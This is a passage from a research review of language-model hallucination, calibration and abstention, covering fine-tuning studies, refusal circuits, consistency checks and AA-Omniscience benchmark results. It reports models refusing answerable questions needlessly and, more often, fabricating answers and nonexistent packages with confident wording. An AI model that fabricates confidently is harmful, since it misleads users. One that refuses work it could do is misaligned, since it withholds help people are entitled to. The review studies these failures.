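Nakkiran and colleagues provide the best evidence on calibration at the level of meaning. Their experiments grouped 50 sampled answers to each question, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, including SimpleQA. Pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, and size made little difference, even below a billion parameters. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a version further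 trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

They also tested their explanation that a model can calibrate its answers only if it can predict them before it starts writing. They trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning makes the final answer hard to predict, which would explain why it worsens calibration on maths.

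These results only partly support the theorem's premise, because they concern answers to given questions rather than unprompted statements. The theory behind them also covers only questions that resemble the training data. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on questions about popular misconceptions.

Calibration also seems to fail for people a model has never encountered. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. Their performance then stayed level for a period nearly proportional to the number of people in the training data. When they began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to make overconfident wrong predictions about people outside that data. A calibrated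 model would have kept using the general statistics for these unfamiliar people.

Ordinary training does not correct this overconfidence, because the unseen people never appear in the source and so never affect the loss. The overconfidence does not contradict the theorem, which concerns calibration on the source. But users who ask about unseen people may get more confident errors than the theorem's premise would suggest. The models were still less confident about unseen people than about people they had seen, so their confidence gave some indication of which answers to doubt.

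How often a model invents an answer also depends on the question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, so every fact had a frequency of zero. The type of relation in the question still helped predict whether a model would make up an answer or decline, a difference that frequency cannot explain.

### Teaching a model new facts after pretraining

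Fine-tuning can make a model give wrong answers to questions it previously answered correctly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

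The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Across all the training runs, a simple formula fitted its accuracy on new test questions well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy in percent = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned)

For a training set of half known and half unknown facts, this gives 40.6 percent when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4 percent once it has learned everything. Stopping early therefore avoided most of the harm. When the model was trained on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from 95.6 percent at the early stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes.

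*Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later studies that also found more hallucination after training on unknown facts, both in long answers and in instruction data. Two proposed explanations are that such training teaches a model to answer even when it hasn't learned the answer, and that the model lacks space, as in the memory bounds. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared these with a third explanation, that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught models invented facts about subjects with either realistic names, such as the fictional city "Bergadena", or random identifiers. Facts with realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, while those with random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million new facts. If a lack of space or a general habit of answering were the main cause,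 the random identifiers should have caused similar forgetting.

Most of this forgetting is avoidable. In the main test, on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 percentage points from its peak. When Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, the drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. No lower bound applies to these errors, because the model had already learned the right answers.

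### What remains unmeasured at full scale

None of the researchers reported a model that met the theorem's conditions and fell below its floor. But few of their experiments could have detected one, because they mostly measured trends or used settings where the floor was too low to matter. The film and biography experiments also used small models, with fewer than a billion parameters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mostly used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, checked its main findings on models of up to 32 billion, and left larger ones to future work.

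Nobody has published the singleton rate of facts in a full pretraining corpus, meaning how much of the corpus consists of facts stated only once. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention two names together, rather than statements of a fact, and discarded questions with no matches. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a search of an 80-billion-parameter model's training data for pages that would help with factual test questions, and confirms that adding such pages raised the scores. The search identified gaps relevant to a particular test but did not measure the singleton rate.

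A random sample of 1,000 facts from a corpus would be enough to estimate the singleton rate to within about 3 percentage points. Checking each fact is difficult because another document among trillions of tokens may state it in different words, or may merely have copied it. Testing the theorem's floor would also require measuring the model's rate of false statements in unprompted text and its miscalibration over whole statements. No study has measured all three for the same large model, so the size of the floor is unknown for any commercial chatbot's pretrained model.

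## Models that are allowed to decline, 2022 to 2026

The chatbots that companies release are allowed to decline questions, so a minimum fabrication rate for their pretrained versions would not by itself determine how often they fabricate in use. The rate in use also depends on whether they can identify which questions to decline, and on whether their training or instructions lead them to decline those questions.

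### Signals of ignorance inside a model

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested whether Anthropic's models could judge their own answers. In one method, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In another, the researchers trained the model to estimate from the question alone how likely it was to answer correctly. Both estimates were informative, but the second was less well calibrated on types of question that this training had not included.

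Disagreement between a model's answers is another signal. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. If ten answers all give the same birthday, the entropy is zero. If they split evenly over five dates, it is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, and the model is probably guessing. The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time.

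Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the mechanism behind declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how its features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, affect one another. Features that favour declining are active by default when someone asks a question, but features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the invented Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

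They suggest that ordinary fabrications can arise in the same way, when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question. A similar error occurs in Guo and Li's model when an unknown person is classified as known. The intervention is good evidence that this mechanism exists in one model, but it does not show what share of fabrications the mechanism causes.

### Why a model answers despite the signal

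In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer, and others come with a passage or set of documents that lacks the necessary information.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues compared the best token for starting an answer with the best token for starting an abstention, such as "Unsure":

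margin = highest score for answering − highest score for declining

The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For one unanswerable question, the best answering token outscored the best declining token by a margin of 3.25, which made it e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or declined in 97.6 percent of cases.

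In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81 percent of the time. But the margin still favoured answering on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent in the best model to 41 percent in the worst. The margin contained some information about which questions to decline, but the models did not always use it.

To find the components responsible, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each attention head and each of the other main processing blocks. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also applying pressure, first to open every gate and then to close it. Components whose gates resisted the pressure made up a median of 5 percent of each model. The ones that pushed the model toward answering were mostly in earlier layers, and the ones that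 pushed it toward declining were mostly in later layers.

Moderately strengthening the later components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from about 30 to 20 percent but raised refusals of answerable questions from 32 to 42 percent. Even strengthening these components a thousandfold did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues did better with a small separate network that uses the components' contributions to decide whether to answer. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the models themselves. Needless refusals fell from 32 to 13 percent. The reported averages imply that answers to unanswerable questions fell much less, from about 30 to 25 percent, so most of the gain came from refusing fewer answerable questions.

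On the study's unanswerable questions, semantic entropy ranked a pair correctly only about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The study did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, such as invented birthdays. Detecting those may require a different signal, because a missing passage leaves evidence in the prompt, whereas a question about a birthday looks much the same whether or not the model has learned the date.

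### Calibration after post-training

Post-training can make a model's probabilities less useful for deciding when to decline. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after. Nakkiran and colleagues later found that many of the instruction-trained models they tested were overconfident too.

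Models can also be overconfident when they state a probability in words. Kalai and colleagues noted that most models had calibration errors above 70 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. A model that is right on 10 percent of the questions but always reports 85 percent confidence would have an error of 75 percent. The GPT-4 figures are based on the model's internal probabilities, so we cannot tell whether overconfidence has grown by comparing the two measurements.

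However, a calibration score does not measure how often a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly and reports zero confidence each time has no calibration error.

### A consistency check on four models

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple procedure for making a model abstain when its own answers disagree. They gave four models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it replied "I don't know".

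They report each model's accuracy and its average score when an error costs one point. The difference between the two is the error rate, so the effect of the check, to within about a percentage point, was:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
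| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three models and a third in Claude. Every model also lost some right answers, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check. For GPT-5, it removed about four errors for each right answer lost.

Of the answers that the systems still gave, between 13 percent (Gemini) and 37 percent (Claude) were wrong. Some were probably errors that the model made twice, which semantic entropy also has trouble detecting. Drawing more samples might catch some of the others.

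### Telling the models what an error costs

In the second part of the experiment, the questions included the scoring rule. With a penalty equivalent to one point per error, including the rule was enough to raise Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.46. Adding the consistency check raised them further, to 0.26 and 0.55, so the check still caught some errors that the models made when given the rule.

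The models did not adjust enough when the penalty for errors was high. At penalties of three and nine points, which call for 75 and 90 percent confidence, all four models had negative average scores without the check, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of three means that less than 75 percent of the answers given were right, despite the instruction. The models abstained more as the threshold rose in all but one comparison, but they remained overconfident.

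Claude's results also show that a model can decline questions it could have answered correctly. Claude's accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent when the question stated that errors carried no penalty. If Claude then answered every question, it was right on roughly a quarter of those it had previously declined. The corresponding figure for GPT-5-mini was about 9 percent, so that model lost fewer correct answers by abstaining.

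### Rewards for declining and for admitting doubt

Reinforcement learning can build the cost of an error into the model itself. He and colleagues did this, with partial success, by training a small transformer to meet stated accuracy targets. Another approach is to reward an honest statement of confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give a probability q along with each answer. The reward was

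1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

If the answer has probability w of being right, the expected reward is highest, at w², when the reported confidence q equals w. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a w of 1/365. It loses about 0.81 on average if it reports 90 percent confidence, and nothing if it reports 0.3 percent. A reward for accuracy alone would be the same for both reports.

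Damani and colleagues found that this training greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy, even on kinds of question the training had not covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Under their reward, the model may still produce a false date, but with a warning that the date is almost certainly wrong. This is a counterexample to the idea that fabrications must be confident, provided the product shows users the warning.

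### Programming requests that nobody can satisfy

Models often fail to use the option to decline when a request seems routine. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no code can satisfy and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests name a software package that nobody has published, and others ask for an algorithm that would break a proven limit.

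The models fabricated something in 54 percent of their responses and refused in 31 percent. Most of the rest were legitimate answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. Two-thirds of the fabrications, or about 36 percent of all responses, came without a caveat. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 130 of 138 examples.

The researchers also included 91 similar requests that code could satisfy. The models wrongly refused these only once in 1,547 responses. Unlike the models in the commit-abstain study, they erred almost entirely by answering requests they should have declined, so they could probably decline more impossible requests without losing much useful work.

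Larger models fabricated less often, especially when requests were theoretically impossible or had contradictory requirements. For these requests, the fabrication rate fell from 84 percent in models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32 percent in those with at least 80 billion. For packages and software features that do not exist, it fell only from 88 to 61 percent. This fits the distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. A model can learn why an algorithm is impossible, but no rule determines which plausible package names are unused. Looking up the name in the package registry settles the question for a model of any size.

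The wording of requests also affected fabrication. The models caught 86 percent of misspelled package names but fabricated code for 94 percent of correctly spelled fictional ones. Presenting a task as routine work instead of as a question raised fabrication by 21 percentage points. The signal that makes a model decline therefore seems to depend partly on whether a request looks suspicious, which is different from whether the model knows enough to fulfil it.

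### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, has tracked abstention in commercial and open models since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models cannot search the web. They are told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer, and that they should answer only if confident.

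A grading model sorts the responses into four groups: correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The test then reports

hallucination rate = i/(i + p + a)

net score = 100 · (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is thus the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get fully right, not among all questions or only those it answers.

A small model that knows almost nothing will have a rate close to zero if it declines nearly every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1 percent.

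A model with a low hallucination rate can still get most of its answers wrong. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from March 2026, the tiny Gemma 3 270M had a hallucination rate of 32 percent and Gemini 3 Pro had one of 91 percent. Gemma was right on less than 1 percent of the questions and wrong on about 32 percent, so roughly 97 percent of its answers were wrong. Gemini was right on 56 percent and wrong on 40 percent, so about 42 percent of its answers were wrong. Gemma's hallucination rate was lower only because it declined much more often.

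The net score has the opposite weakness. A model that declines every question gets zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Accuracy, the hallucination rate and the net score are informative only when read together.

### Results from November 2025 to December 2026

At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Scores have improved greatly since then. The table shows some of the leading models, with the missing figures worked out from the definitions above:

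| Results from | Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
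| December 2026, new question set | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

The two Gemini 3 models are the most informative pair. Their accuracy was almost the same, but the newer one gave wrong answers to 22 percent of the questions, compared with 40 percent for the older one. Google evidently found a way to remove nearly half of the errors while losing almost no right answers. Not every developer had made the same change by April. In the Artificial Analysis figures, GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate than either Gemini model, but it still answered most of the questions it could not get right.

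The last row is not directly comparable with the others because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67, so it was wrong on about 79 − 67 = 12 percent of the questions. Fable 5.2 makes few errors mainly because it gets so many questions right. Of the 21 percent it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to about 12/21, or 57 percent.

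### Two Gemini models at 4 percent

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each have a hallucination rate of about 4 percent on the new questions. Unlike MiniCPM5-1B, Carbon has both a low rate and substantial knowledge. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Carbon has the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45 percent of the questions correctly.

The ranking sets an upper limit on Carbon's accuracy. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon cannot have scored above 64. Since its hallucination rate is 4.2 percent, its accuracy is at most about 66 percent. The same calculation gives about the same limit for Argon.

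If Carbon's accuracy is between 45 and 66 percent, it is wrong on 1 to 2 percent of all the questions, and at most about 5 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. About 13 percent of Fable 5.2's answers are wrong. Carbon achieves this lower error rate by leaving between a third and just over half of the questions without a full answer, compared with about 9 percent for Fable 5.2.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of one point, Fable has the higher net score. If the penalty were five points, Fable would score about 19 and Carbon would score at least 33, assuming the lowest accuracy in Carbon's range.

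Carbon's 4.2 percent is a measurement of one model, not a limit on what any model can achieve, although Voss describes it as an error floor. It also depends on the settings. The 4 percent figures are for Carbon with medium reasoning and Argon with high reasoning. When Carbon launched, Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge.

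These results are the best evidence that a capable model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. They count against any version of the confidence claim that sets a high minimum rate of fabrication for models with moderate coverage. They do not show that the remaining errors can be removed, or that a model can reach Carbon's error rate with Fable's accuracy.

### What the benchmark leaves open

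The rise in scores fits the argument that evaluations shape how readily models guess. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*), so developers can now improve a prominent score by reducing wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. But nobody has shown that the ranking changed how developers train models, and customers also have reasons to want fewer errors.

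Developers could have tuned their models to this test. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions and keeps the others private. Across 86 models, average net scores on the two groups differed by only 0.2 points, which is good evidence against widespread memorization of the published answers. This comparison would not detect a model that had learned to be cautious specifically when given short, difficult questions and told to abstain when unsure. Such a model might fabricate more in a long report or an ordinary conversation, where users seldom give that instruction.

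No score on the benchmark could settle the claim about every input, because a test never covers every model or every input. Even if a model made no errors on 6,000 questions, we could be 95 percent confident only that it errs on fewer than about one in 2,000 similar questions. Other kinds of question could be much harder.
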